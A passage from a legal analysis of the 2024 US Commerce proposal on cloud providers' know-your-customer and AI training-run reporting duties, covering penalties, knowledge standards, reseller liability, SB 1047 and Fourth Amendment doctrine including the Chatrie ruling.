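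That guidance supports neither number, because it leaves open how long investigators need the records. BSA did not explain why 90 days would be enough. Victims often discover an intrusion months after it began, and tracing it to a particular server takes even longer. The SCA lets investigators order a provider to preserve records while they seek a subpoena or warrant, but only records the provider still has. American banks must keep customers' identifying details for five years after an account closes, so two years is not extreme by that standard.

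European law is also less of an obstacle to the longer period than BSA implied. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. But in 2020 the same court accepted that governments may require companies to keep data on users' civil identity. It allowed general retention of IP addresses only for serious purposes and for no longer than strictly necessary. On that reasoning, a two-year rule for names would be fairly easy to defend in Europe, but the cloud rule's log of IP addresses, with the date and time of each access, would be much harder to justify.

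The right retention period also depends on the customer. Someone who rents a server for an afternoon to send malicious traffic has usually done the damage by the time the account closes. A developer, though, might close its account when training ends and release the model six months later. Under BSA's limit, the provider could have deleted the developer's identity records before anyone outside the company had used the model.

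## Deciding what cloud providers are liable for

A cloud provider subject to the 2024 proposal would have risked a fine from Commerce if it failed to report a foreign customer's training run, and a lawsuit from the customer if it disclosed information that the SCA or a contract protected. A provider unsure whether to report a rental would have compared these two risks, which were very unequal.

### Penalties for failing to report

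The cloud rule took its penalties from IEEPA. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know-Your-Customer, Other Requirements for IaaS Providers*, the government enforces most of its economic sanctions with the same penalties. The fixed civil maximum of $250,000 per violation rises with inflation and had reached $377,700 by 2025. The alternative maximum, twice the value of the transaction, matters much more for frontier training. Renting 20,000 H100 chips for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours, would cost $57.6 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Failing to report that rental could have brought a fine of up to $115 million. Commerce would have had to explain any proposed fine in writing and give the provider 30 days to contest it.

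A civil fine generally required no guilty state of mind, so a provider that forgot its annual certification would have violated the rule. But a provider had to file a training report only when it had "knowledge" of the transaction.

Criminal penalties applied only to someone who acted "willfully", which in criminal law usually means knowing that the conduct is illegal. The proposal's preamble used a lower standard, "intentionally or knowingly" violating the rule. A manager who knew about a training run but did not realise that the company had to report it might have acted knowingly but not wilfully. IEEPA uses "willfully", so a court would have applied the stricter test.

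BSA opposed any criminal penalties. It called them disproportionate, argued that the civil fines were more than enough, and warned that the threat of prison would make foreign providers more attractive. But Commerce could not have granted this request in full, because IEEPA makes it a crime to wilfully violate any regulation issued under the statute. The Justice Department could therefore have prosecuted even if the rule had left the penalties out. Commerce could at most have promised to refer only serious cases, such as deliberate concealment.

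### What counts as knowledge

The cloud rule's definition of knowledge, which included awareness of a high probability and wilful blindness, came from Commerce's export regulations. In its commentary on enforcement, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a violation as failing to report a transaction that the provider "knows or should know" about. "Should know" normally covers facts that a careful company would have discovered, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. A provider could fail that test without suspecting anything, let alone being aware of a high probability. The definition would probably have prevailed in court, but a cautious provider would have planned for the stricter "should know" standard.

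The rule also extended the reporting duty to any transaction that "could result" in training a model whose capabilities "could be used" for malicious cyber activity. A provider therefore had to report even if it knew only that this was possible. Anyone who rents out 20,000 linked AI chips knows that the customer could train a large model on them, whatever the customer plans.

i2Coalition concluded that providers would have to treat every transaction involving a foreign customer and an AI model as reportable, since even a model that generates phone numbers could help a criminal. The law firm Wilson Sonsini similarly warned that, under a broad definition, Commerce might receive reports on nearly every foreign party training a model. A published compute threshold would have removed most of these reports. It would still have covered some large customers that were only running finished models,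 because their machines could have trained one.

Commenters also feared that providers would have to inspect customers' workloads. The rule did not expressly require this. Under Commerce's guidance, exporters, who work under the same definition, may accept a customer's statements unless there are warning signs, though they may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. But the fear was reasonable, because each cloud provider would have had to describe on its certification form the "mechanisms, services, software, systems, or tools" it used to detect covered training runs. A provider without any would have had to tell Commerce so every year.

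Confidential computing prevents a provider from seeing its customers' work, which raises the question of whether the provider is being wilfully blind. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately acts to avoid confirming it. A provider that offers encryption to everyone for security would not meet that description, but one that suspected a particular customer and then urged that customer to turn on encryption might.

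### Answering for foreign resellers

Foreign resellers would have needed identification programs, but Commerce gave itself no direct means of enforcing this. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that enforcement rested "squarely" with the American provider. If a provider received evidence that a reseller had no program, or was not making good-faith efforts to prevent abuse, the provider would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* reads this knowledge requirement to include constructive knowledge.

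The enforcement section was harsher. It prohibited "continuing to transact with a foreign reseller that fails to implement or maintain" a program, and did not mention whether the provider had to know of the failure. Read literally, it meant Commerce could have fined a provider whose reseller had deceived it. The standard for training reports was more lenient. A provider had to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its resellers complied, and to suspend any that did not correct a violation.

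The deadlines for those reports could conflict. A reseller had 15 days to report to the provider, counted from the transaction or from when it learned that the transaction was reportable. The provider had to forward the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller discovered on day 40 that a customer was training a covered model, it could file on time on day 55, but the provider would have missed its deadline by 25 days. Commerce could have fixed this by counting the provider's deadline from the day the provider received the report.

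BSA objected that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems, so they cannot judge its good faith. It asked Commerce to drop the duty to close resellers' accounts for lack of good faith. i2Coalition asked Commerce to count only companies that resell with the provider's express authorisation, so that providers would not have to answer for resellers they had never approved. Both requests seem fair. A provider can demand a copy of a reseller's program and cut off a reseller that refuses, but it cannot easily check whether staff in another country follow the program.

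American resellers would have counted as providers and been responsible for their own compliance. The proposal allowed them to use their supplier's program by agreement, and Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024) advised small resellers to consider doing so. The proposal did not specify who would be liable if the supplier's program was inadequate.

### The penalties in SB 1047

California's vetoed bill would have placed similar duties on operators of computing clusters, at much lower cost. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered clusters that could be used to train AI and met the same speed and network thresholds as in Order 14110. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and assess whether it intended to train one. The operator would also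 have had to be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

An operator that neglected these duties faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Operators faced no criminal penalties. The duties covered American customers as well as foreign ones. They depended on the amount of compute, so the operator did not have to judge what a model could do.

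The California Legislature's *SB 1047* also limited the use of contracts to avoid liability. It voided terms that waived liability under the bill, or that shifted it to someone in exchange for access to "a developer's products or services". That wording might not have stopped a company that only provided cloud services from requiring a customer to reimburse its fines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have had more difficulty using such a term if their own models made them developers under the bill.

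### Suits by customers

Section 2707 of title 18 lets a customer sue a provider that knowingly or intentionally violates the SCA. Filing a report is a deliberate act, so a provider could hardly argue that the disclosure was accidental. The customer can recover legal fees, plus its actual losses and any profit the provider made from the violation, with a minimum of $1,000 in damages. Some appeals courts, including the Fourth Circuit in *Van Alstyne v. Electronic Scriptorium* (2009), award that minimum only to someone who proves an actual loss. A court may add punitive damages if the violation was wilful or intentional.

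Section 2707 also provides a complete defence for good-faith reliance on a court order, a grand jury subpoena, or a "legislative" or "statutory authorization". Regulations are not on the list, but a provider could argue that the cloud rule carried out a statute, IEEPA. In *Sams v. Yahoo!* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a provider qualifies if the subpoena looks valid and the provider has no notice that it may be unlawful. BSA's members would have had difficulty meeting the second condition, because their association had told Commerce that the reports appeared to violate the SCA. They could have answered that Commerce had considered the objection and rejected it in a final rule.

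IEEPA offers better protection, though neither BSA nor i2Coalition discussed it. Section 1702(a)(3) of title 50 protects a person from liability in any court for "anything done or omitted in good faith" in reliance on the statute or a regulation under it. A court could therefore hold that the SCA forbade the reports and still refuse to award damages against a provider that had filed them as ordered. The DPA has a similar clause, which expressly applies even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. Neither clause would stop a customer from asking a court to block future reports, and neither binds a foreign court.

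Providers have less legal protection when they report as a precaution. If a provider reported a rental that the rule did not cover, the customer could argue that no regulation had required the disclosure. The usual contract exception for legally required disclosures would not apply either. The provider would have to persuade a court that it had made the mistake in good faith. The customer would still have to prove a loss to recover contract damages, and standard cloud contracts usually limit the provider's liability.

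| Exposure | Who enforces it | State of mind | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing training report under the cloud rule | Commerce | Knowledge of the transaction | Up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Wilful violation of the cloud rule | Justice Department | Wilfulness | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Breach of a cluster operator's duties under SB 1047 | California attorney general | None specified | Up to $50,000, then $100,000; $10 million for related violations |
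| Unlawful disclosure under the SCA | Customer | Knowing or intentional | Actual losses and the provider's profits, or at least $1,000; possibly punitive damages |

A provider in doubt would therefore usually have reported. In the earlier example, staying silent risked a fine of up to $115 million, while reporting risked a lawsuit that the customer might well lose. American banks have a similar incentive to over-report. Congress gave them explicit immunity for reports of suspicious activity, including voluntary ones, so their customers have little recourse.

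### The case for giving providers duties

Most comments on the cloud rule came from companies that wanted less responsibility. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers should have legal obligations because regulators otherwise depend on what AI developers choose to disclose. They propose that providers secure models against theft, keep records of compute use, verify customers' activities and, in some cases, cut off customers that break the rules. Airlines already do similar work when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding, as do banks when they try to prevent money laundering.

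Heim and colleagues also answer some of the industry's claims about what providers can see. They argue that billing records and basic technical data would probably let providers develop ways to distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model, and to measure the compute used, without opening customers' files. They accept that customers may try to disguise their workloads, and that a provider cannot currently check the type of training data, or whether a customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to code and data. The case for requiring providers to report compute is therefore much stronger than the case for requiring them to judge a model's capabilities.

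Under a "should know" standard, a provider's duty would grow as monitoring tools became common, because a careful company would use them. The duty would not grow this way under an actual-knowledge standard, and providers would have less reason to build the tools.

Heim and colleagues cite as a precedent laws that oblige providers to detect and report images of child sexual abuse, but the main American statute requires only reporting, which suggests a more limited duty. That duty begins when a provider has actual knowledge of an apparent violation, and the statute expressly does not require anyone to monitor customers or search for illegal material. Congress also gave providers substantial protection from lawsuits over their reports. A compute rule built on that model would apply in fewer situations and give providers clearer immunity than the cloud rule did.

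### Certifications, safe harbours and customers who lie

A safe harbour is a set of steps that protects a company from liability even if things go wrong. i2Coalition proposed several for identity checks, open to providers whose policies or contracts let them suspend customers for illegal use:

- Mass-market services for individuals and small businesses would need no identity checks.
- For other services, a US IP address, a US billing address or the customer's own certification would be enough to treat the customer as American. The provider would not have to ask an American customer about its owners.
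- A provider could accept a foreign individual's statement of identity unless it had specific reasons to doubt it.
- For a foreign company, the provider would have to ask for its owners' names at least twice in good faith, and then once a year. It would be protected even if the company never answered.

The second of these would protect providers from liability for a trick that another commenter expected attackers to use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) predicted that malicious customers would recruit Americans to open accounts for them, or invent American identities supported by a US IP address. Under i2Coalition's wording, that address alone would satisfy the rule, with no exception for a provider that knew the customer was foreign. This weak check may be acceptable for a small web server,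 but it makes little sense for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

i2Coalition also wanted providers to rely on customers' certifications for training reports, and cited a federal rule on television captions as a precedent for relying on certifications. Under that rule, a distributor may accept a programme supplier's certification and is not responsible if it is false, "unless the video programming distributor knows or should have known". Copying those words would bring back constructive knowledge, and with it the pressure to inspect. Protecting every provider that lacked actual knowledge would remove the pressure, but would reward providers for asking as little as possible.

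Commerce could have avoided both problems by naming the warning signs in advance and limiting them to ones that show up in records providers already keep. Suppose a customer rents 60,000 H100s for 60 days and certifies that its training run will stay below 10^26 operations. At full speed the chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in that time, so a single run using all of them would have to average less than a third of full speed to stay below the certified limit. That mismatch would justify a written question to the customer, though it would not prove that the customer had lied, because it might be doing several smaller runs. A provider that asked and saved the answer could keep its protection.

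A customer could also split one training run between two providers, each of which would see only half the compute. Neither would have reason to doubt a false certification, so fining them for accepting it would be unfair. The cloud rule already prohibited false statements made to Commerce "indirectly through any other person", which would cover a customer whose lie reached Commerce in a provider's report. Punishing that customer would still be difficult if it had no people or property in the United States.

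### Exemption for deterring abuse

Commerce offered to exempt a provider from the standard identity checks if it approved the provider's program for identifying, detecting and responding to signs of malicious activity. The provider would need senior managers' approval for the program and would have to train staff and oversee its resellers. Commerce would also consider whether the provider had joined an industry consortium for sharing threat data. The exemption did not cover training reports, so it would not have reduced the liability that matters most for compute monitoring.

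The industry liked the idea of an exemption but objected to the terms. Commerce set no deadline for its decisions and could revoke an exemption "at any time". The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that a provider whose exemption ended would suddenly be in violation, because it would have no identification program in place. One of i2Coalition's members had estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year to build one.

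BSA asked for a decision deadline, an exemption while a provider's application was pending, written reasons for a refusal or revocation, and a chance to appeal or fix the problem. It would have preferred an exemption for any provider that met recognised cybersecurity standards, without a formal application. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted abuse deterrence to be the normal route, and asked Commerce to pause the one-year compliance period while a provider made a good-faith attempt to set up a program.

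An internal appeal would have been useful, but even without one, providers could have challenged a refusal or revocation in court as arbitrary under the APA. A grace period after revocation would have helped more, because a company may not be able to withstand being in violation for as long as a lawsuit takes. Commerce could have kept the power to act immediately when an attack was under way.

### Duties adopted or proposed since 2025

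The legal basis for the identity checks is still in place. In a notice for the Federal Register, President Trump continued the underlying cyber emergency for another year from April 2026 and listed Order 13984 among the measures taken under it. Commerce could still adopt the checks and enforce them with IEEPA's penalties.

Export controls already affect some cloud business. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, Commerce warned that companies may need a licence to supply advanced chips to some foreign cloud providers. The warning applies if the company knows that the provider will train AI models for customers headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It also covers Americans who support such training, who could include a cloud company renting out its own machines. The export regulations'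 definition of knowledge applies here too, but a provider must know much more than under the cloud rule. It must know of the prohibited use, not just that a Chinese customer could train a powerful model.

Commerce's revised licensing policy of January 2026 requires advance assurances for sales of certain advanced chips to China. Applicants must show, among other things, that the buyer has procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Because customer checks are a condition of getting the chips, the government does not have to prove later what a provider knew. The policy applies to buyers of exported chips, not to American data centres.

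The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting Commerce require licences when certain foreigners use restricted chips over a network. Violations would fall under the export control statute, whose maximum penalties closely resemble IEEPA's. They are a civil fine of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Commerce would decide in its regulations how much a provider had to know to be in violation. Civil liability under export law does not require knowledge unless the rule in question does. If Commerce's rule did not require it, Commerce could fine a provider that had checked a customer carefully but was deceived into renting chips to a front company.

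## Testing the rule against the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from "unreasonable searches and seizures". It binds the government, not private companies. Investigators looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if they show probable cause to believe a particular place contains evidence. Both 2024 rules would have collected information without warrants, so their legality under the amendment depends on whether this would have been a search and, if so, whether it would have been reasonable.

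A cloud customer could claim that its provider's reports invaded the customer's privacy. Lu analyses this claim. A provider or developer could also object to handing over its own business records, and courts judge that objection by older, more lenient rules on inspections and compulsory reports.

### Whether the provider acts for the government

If a company searches its customers' files for its own reasons and gives the police what it finds, the company's search does not violate the Amendment. It may do so if the company was acting for the government. The Supreme Court has not settled on a test, and the federal appeals courts, each of which covers a region called a circuit, use several. Lu describes three:

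- The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends.
- The First Circuit weighs the government's role in starting the search, its control over the search, and the company's main aim.
- The Sixth and Eighth Circuits treat a company as a government agent if it performed a public function, if the government compelled the search, or if the two cooperated closely enough.

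Most of the recent cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Email and storage companies compute a hash of each file, a short string derived from its contents, and compare it with the hashes of known illegal images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the defendant argued that the government had compelled Google to scan his files. The Sixth Circuit disagreed because the law required Google to report images it knew about but not to look for them. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for its scans.

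Lu concludes that the cloud rule would not have made providers government agents either, because it required them to report what they knew and did not require scanning. Providers already measure usage to run and bill their services. They could also cite their own policies against illegal or harmful uses as a business reason for investigating a customer. Lu would expect a different answer if a rule made providers examine training data. There is no public sign that the leading providers do this now, so a court would struggle to believe they had started for private reasons.

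Commenters such as i2Coalition thought that holding providers liable for what they should have known would force them to inspect customers' work. Lu's own reading of the duty to flag models by capability supports this view. If a provider can comply only by examining a customer's data, the rule compels a search in practice, regardless of its wording on scanning.

*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which Lu does not discuss, suggests that a court would look at the rule's practical effect. Federal regulations required railways to give their crews some drug and alcohol tests and permitted others. The Supreme Court held that the Amendment covered even the permitted tests, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests, and arranged to share the results. Commerce's cloud rule would have required each provider to describe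 every year the tools it used to detect covered training runs. Unlike the statute on child abuse images, the rule did not disclaim a duty to monitor customers.

Lu's conclusion is therefore sound for a rule with a numerical compute threshold and an actual-knowledge standard, but doubtful for a rule based on what a model could do that punishes a provider for what it should have known.

Whether a provider is acting as the government's agent matters only for what the provider does to find information. It does not decide whether the government may demand information the provider already has, because the government itself makes that demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), officers ordered phone companies to hand over existing records, and the Supreme Court considered whether the customer had a right to privacy in them without first asking whether the companies were government agents.

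### What officials may open after a provider flags a customer

If a provider searches privately and reports a suspicious customer, officials may repeat the provider's search, but they may not go beyond it without a warrant or another exception to the warrant requirement. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a government agent went beyond Google's search by opening email attachments that Google's software had matched by hash but no Google employee had viewed. The Second Circuit took the same view in *United States v. Maher* (2024), because an officer learned more by viewing the image than he could from its hash. In *United States v. Ackerman*, the Tenth Circuit objected that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had opened an email that AOL had not examined.

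The Sixth Circuit was more lenient in the Google case. It asked whether there was a "virtual certainty" that the officer would learn nothing beyond what the private search had revealed, and a hash match was reliable enough to meet that test.

Software that flags suspicious AI training would probably fail this test. A hash match shows that a customer's file is almost certainly identical to a known file, whereas a usage pattern can at most suggest that somebody is training a large model and reveals very little about what the model will do. Even in the Sixth Circuit, Commerce could hardly rely on such a flag to open the customer's code or data without a warrant.

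### Whether encryption creates a right to privacy

Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have used a two-part test for privacy. The person must actually expect privacy, and society must regard that expectation as reasonable. A customer that encrypts its files easily meets the first part. Scholars disagree about whether encryption helps meet the second.

Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Amendment has not historically protected. On this view, police who lawfully obtain a coded letter may decipher it.

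Other scholars compare encryption to a locked briefcase. Courts generally protect the contents of a closed container when the owner has taken reasonable steps to conceal them. In 2009 a federal court in Texas likened encrypted files to items in an opaque container. In 2014 a court in New York treated a laptop's password and encryption as evidence of a reasonable expectation of privacy, though it upheld the search on another ground. Lu favours this view and answers Kerr's comparison by arguing that encryption keeps people out as a lock does. A linguist can translate a letter and a clever reader can break a simple code, but nobody can guess a modern encryption key.

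The dispute matters less for compute monitoring than Lu's treatment suggests. Kerr's argument concerns encrypted text that the government already holds lawfully. A cloud customer would first object that Commerce may not obtain its files at all. If officials had to make the provider access a protected machine to copy them, the customer could object to that intrusion even if Kerr is right about encryption. The customer also does not need encryption to have a right to privacy. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit protected the contents of ordinary email.

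Lu also relies on two Supreme Court cases about mobile phones. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court held that police need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, though not their pockets. It stressed how much a phone holds and how sensitive the contents are. In *Carpenter*, the Court held that obtaining seven days of a phone's location records from a wireless carrier was a search. Lu infers that cloud storage deserves at least as much protection, since it holds far more data and customers deliberately protect it.

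Both cases were about the private lives of individuals, though, and it is companies that train frontier models. Lu answers that training data often contains confidential information about health or finances. But the customer is rarely the person the data describes, and as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Wilson*, Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so nobody can claim them on someone else's behalf. A better argument for the customer is that its training data and model weights are its own papers. Companies have rights in their papers, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that they cannot claim the same privacy as individuals.

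### Records that another company holds

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which is unrelated to the later Google case, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). *Miller* held that a bank customer had no right to privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith* held the same for the phone numbers a person dials. *Carpenter* made an exception for phone location records because they reveal so much about a person's life and because people who carry phones don't meaningfully choose to share them.

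Account data clearly falls under the third-party doctrine, because customers give their names and payment details to the provider so that it can use them. Appeals courts have also refused to protect IP addresses, and Lu expects them to treat usage logs and records of compute purchases the same way.

The doctrine helps the government much less with customer content. *Smith* distinguished the numbers a caller dials from what the caller says. A customer that holds its own encryption keys has not revealed its files to the provider in any ordinary sense, because the provider cannot read them.

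*United States v. Soybel* (2021), which Lu cites on this point, can be used against Lu's argument as well as for it. The Seventh Circuit observed that a phone creates location records passively, while an internet user has to act to create IP records. Lu reasons by analogy that a customer choosing encryption takes a deliberate step to keep its data private. But the court treated the user's deliberate act as a reason to deny protection, because it made the disclosure voluntary. A customer that orders 20,000 chips for 60 days has disclosed its compute use to the provider just as deliberately.

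### What Chatrie changes

Lu's Note came out before the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court's most important ruling on digital records since *Carpenter*. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant for Google's location records on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

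On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's records. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

The government had argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's optional location service. The majority rejected both arguments. It held that where the Amendment applies, it applies regardless of how much the government obtains. It added that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires opting in to some service, and that opting in does not amount to sharing private information with the company.

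For cloud customers, the most useful passage compares location records with emails, documents and photographs. The majority said that a user "reasonably views" such material "as his own", even when Google stores it. Training data and model weights are also files that a customer stores on another company's servers. This reasoning does not depend on encryption. Gorsuch's approach arguably helps customers even more. He treated the location records as Chatrie's personal property because Chatrie could edit, export and delete them, and because Google had promised to protect them from unauthorised access. Cloud customers have similar control over their files. Gorsuch also cited state laws that treat computer data as property, including the law in Virginia, where many of the country's largest data centres are located.

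Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) argues that the ruling sharply limits the third-party doctrine. Kerr called it "an expansive pro-privacy opinion" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. Peikoff (2026), in *The Supreme Court stood up for privacy*, says its effect on other kinds of digital records is unclear. Some courts had been moving toward less privacy protection. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

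The cautious reading is safer for usage data. The majority distinguished bank and telephone records without overruling the cases about them, and it relied on the role of smartphones in daily life. Most people don't need to rent thousands of AI chips to take part in modern society. In dissent, Justice Alito wrote that the third-party doctrine still covered Amazon purchase histories and payment logs, though he doubted that the ruling's limits would last.

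The government still cannot defend a demand for usage data merely by saying that the provider created the record, since wireless carriers created the records in *Carpenter*. It would have to show that the record reveals little about private life and that the customer truly shared it. It could show both fairly easily for a total number of operations. That total may reveal a valuable business plan, but not a person's friendships or religion, and the customer wants the provider to measure its usage accurately because the bill depends on it.

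The answer is less certain for more detailed records. A second-by-second log of memory use and network traffic could help an expert work out how a model is built, and few customers want their provider to study that. A log of IP addresses with the time of every access can show roughly where a person was. Google's location service drew partly on IP addresses. If a provider had to send such a log to the government, an individual American customer could now argue that *Chatrie* protects it, despite the earlier rulings on IP addresses.

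### Consent through terms of service

Valid consent removes the need for a warrant. In 2024, Kerr surveyed the cases on terms of service and found that courts were divided. Some treat the terms as controlling. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a user had consented to Microsoft's search of his cloud folders by accepting terms that let the company examine the folders to enforce its rules. A Minnesota appeals court reached a similar result for Dropbox. By contrast, the Sixth Circuit held in *Warshak* that a user could reasonably expect privacy from the government even though the email company had a right to open messages. The court left open whether a sweeping agreement could defeat that expectation, but doubted that many would.

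In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a federal court in New York took a middle position. It held that accepting terms of service does not destroy a user's expectation of privacy but can amount to consent if the terms give clear enough notice. The court found that a passing reference to law enforcement was too vague, but that a policy saying the company would actively help the police was enough. Kerr thinks terms of service should be irrelevant to consent. Courts that disagree still have to consider what the user understood, and many users scroll past the terms.

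None of the three largest cloud providers says it will monitor customers' content for law enforcement. They reserve the right to make disclosures that the law requires, but a court should not treat that clause as a waiver of constitutional rights. If it were, the government could remove the Amendment's protection from any stored file by passing a rule that required disclosure. *Chatrie* also makes general warnings less useful to the government. Alito pointed out that Google had told users it might share location information with law enforcement. The majority still found a search, and noted that the prompt to turn on the service did not explain how Google might give the data to the government.

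A customer's signed agreement to a defined report would be much stronger evidence of consent, though that evidence would be weaker if a federal rule made every American provider demand the agreement. So consent is a reasonable extra safeguard for usage reports, which probably don't require it under the Fourth Amendment, but a poor basis for compulsory access to customer content.

### Bank reports and hotel registers

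The government often makes businesses keep records and file reports without a warrant. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records of customers' transactions and report cash transactions over $10,000 to the Treasury. The Court held that keeping the records was not a search, because the government still needed legal process to see them. It also held that the reports did not violate the banks' own rights, because the banks were parties to the transactions and the reports were limited in scope and related to a legitimate purpose.

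The Court did not decide whether the domestic reports violated depositors' rights, because none of the depositors who sued had alleged a transaction large enough to report. Two of the six justices in the majority also warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions".

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a more intrusive scheme. Los Angeles made hotels record each guest's name, address, vehicle and payment method, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could go to jail for six months. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement because operators could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before facing punishment. The city could fix this by using administrative subpoenas, which a hotel could challenge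 in court. The hotels did not contest the duty to keep the records.

The cloud rule's identity checks resemble the record-keeping in both cases, because the provider would keep the customer's details until investigators used legal process to get them. The checks are therefore fairly safe under the Fourth Amendment, though they face other objections about their cost and statutory basis.

The cloud rule's training reports resemble the bank reports in *Shultz* more than the hotel inspections in *Patel*. A provider would send Commerce a document on listed subjects by a deadline, and no officer would come to search its files. The provider is also a party to the rental, as a bank is to a deposit, but not to what the customer does on the rented machines. *Shultz* therefore supports requiring reports about the dates and size of the rental much more strongly than reports about the model. The comparison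 would be closer if Commerce had set a numerical threshold like the Treasury's $10,000.

Commerce's power to ask open-ended follow-up questions comes much closer to the scheme struck down in *Patel*. The draft let a provider contest a proposed fine but offered no neutral review of the question itself. A provider might have been able to sue before the 15-day deadline for answering, though it is unclear whether that would satisfy *Patel*. Commerce could have met the objection by letting a provider challenge a question before any penalty applied.

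Routine reports can also become unreasonable because of their scale. In 2019, a federal judge blocked New York City's requirement that platforms file monthly reports on home rentals, based on the platforms' rights in their own business records. The city had demanded data on huge numbers of hosts without individual suspicion or a tailored justification. A report on the few foreign customers that train frontier models would be far narrower. But if i2Coalition was right that providers would have to report every foreign customer working with any AI model, the New York ruling would be a serious problem for the cloud rule.

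The developer reporting rule falls under a different line of cases, because a developer that has told nobody about its training plans has not lost its privacy under the third-party doctrine. Under *Morton Salt*, however, an agency may demand a company's own information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court upheld an order for compliance reports in that case and said that even "nothing more than official curiosity" could justify such a request to a corporation. The rule's numerical thresholds and listed topics fit that standard well. The DPA also requires the government to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before using section 705.

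Section 705 mentions inspecting premises, but to inspect a developer's offices or data centre, Commerce would need a warrant or the developer's consent, or at least a procedure that let the developer object first. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, but AI development has no comparable history of regulation. In *Patel*, the Court counted only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard.

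### Foreign customers

The Amendment protects "the people", and the Supreme Court has read that phrase to exclude many foreigners. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American agents had searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Court held that the Amendment did not apply, because he had no voluntary connection with the United States and the property was abroad. In 2020 the Court said more broadly that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution.

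A foreign customer of an American provider might answer that its files are on a server in the United States. Courts have tended to reject that argument in surveillance cases. In *United States v. Mohamud* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the government needed no warrant to collect a foreigner's emails, even inside the United States, because the foreigner was abroad and had no Fourth Amendment rights. A foreign company with offices and staff in the United States would have a better claim. No court has applied these rulings to rented AI chips.

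The cloud rule's training reports covered only foreign persons, and the proposal counted anyone located in the United States as a US person. Most customers in those reports would therefore have had no Fourth Amendment claim. Lu's analysis of customers' rights matters much more for a rule that also covers American developers, such as the computing-cluster duties in California's SB 1047. But an American provider keeps its own rights under *Patel* whoever its customers are, so it could still object to an open-ended demand for records about a customer in Beijing.

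### Results for each kind of information

The table gives the likely result when the information concerns an American company, assuming that the agency has statutory authority.

| Kind of information | Demand to a cloud provider | Demand to the developer itself |
|---|---|---|
| Account data | Lawful, with some doubt about long, time-stamped IP logs | Lawful |
| Usage data | Probably lawful for totals and dates; uncertain for detailed technical logs | Lawful if the request is defined and relevant |
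| Capability assessments | Probably lawful for facts that the provider already knows from its own records; a search if it must open the customer's files | Probably lawful for existing test results |
| Customer content | Usually requires a warrant | Possible by subpoena if the developer can object in court |

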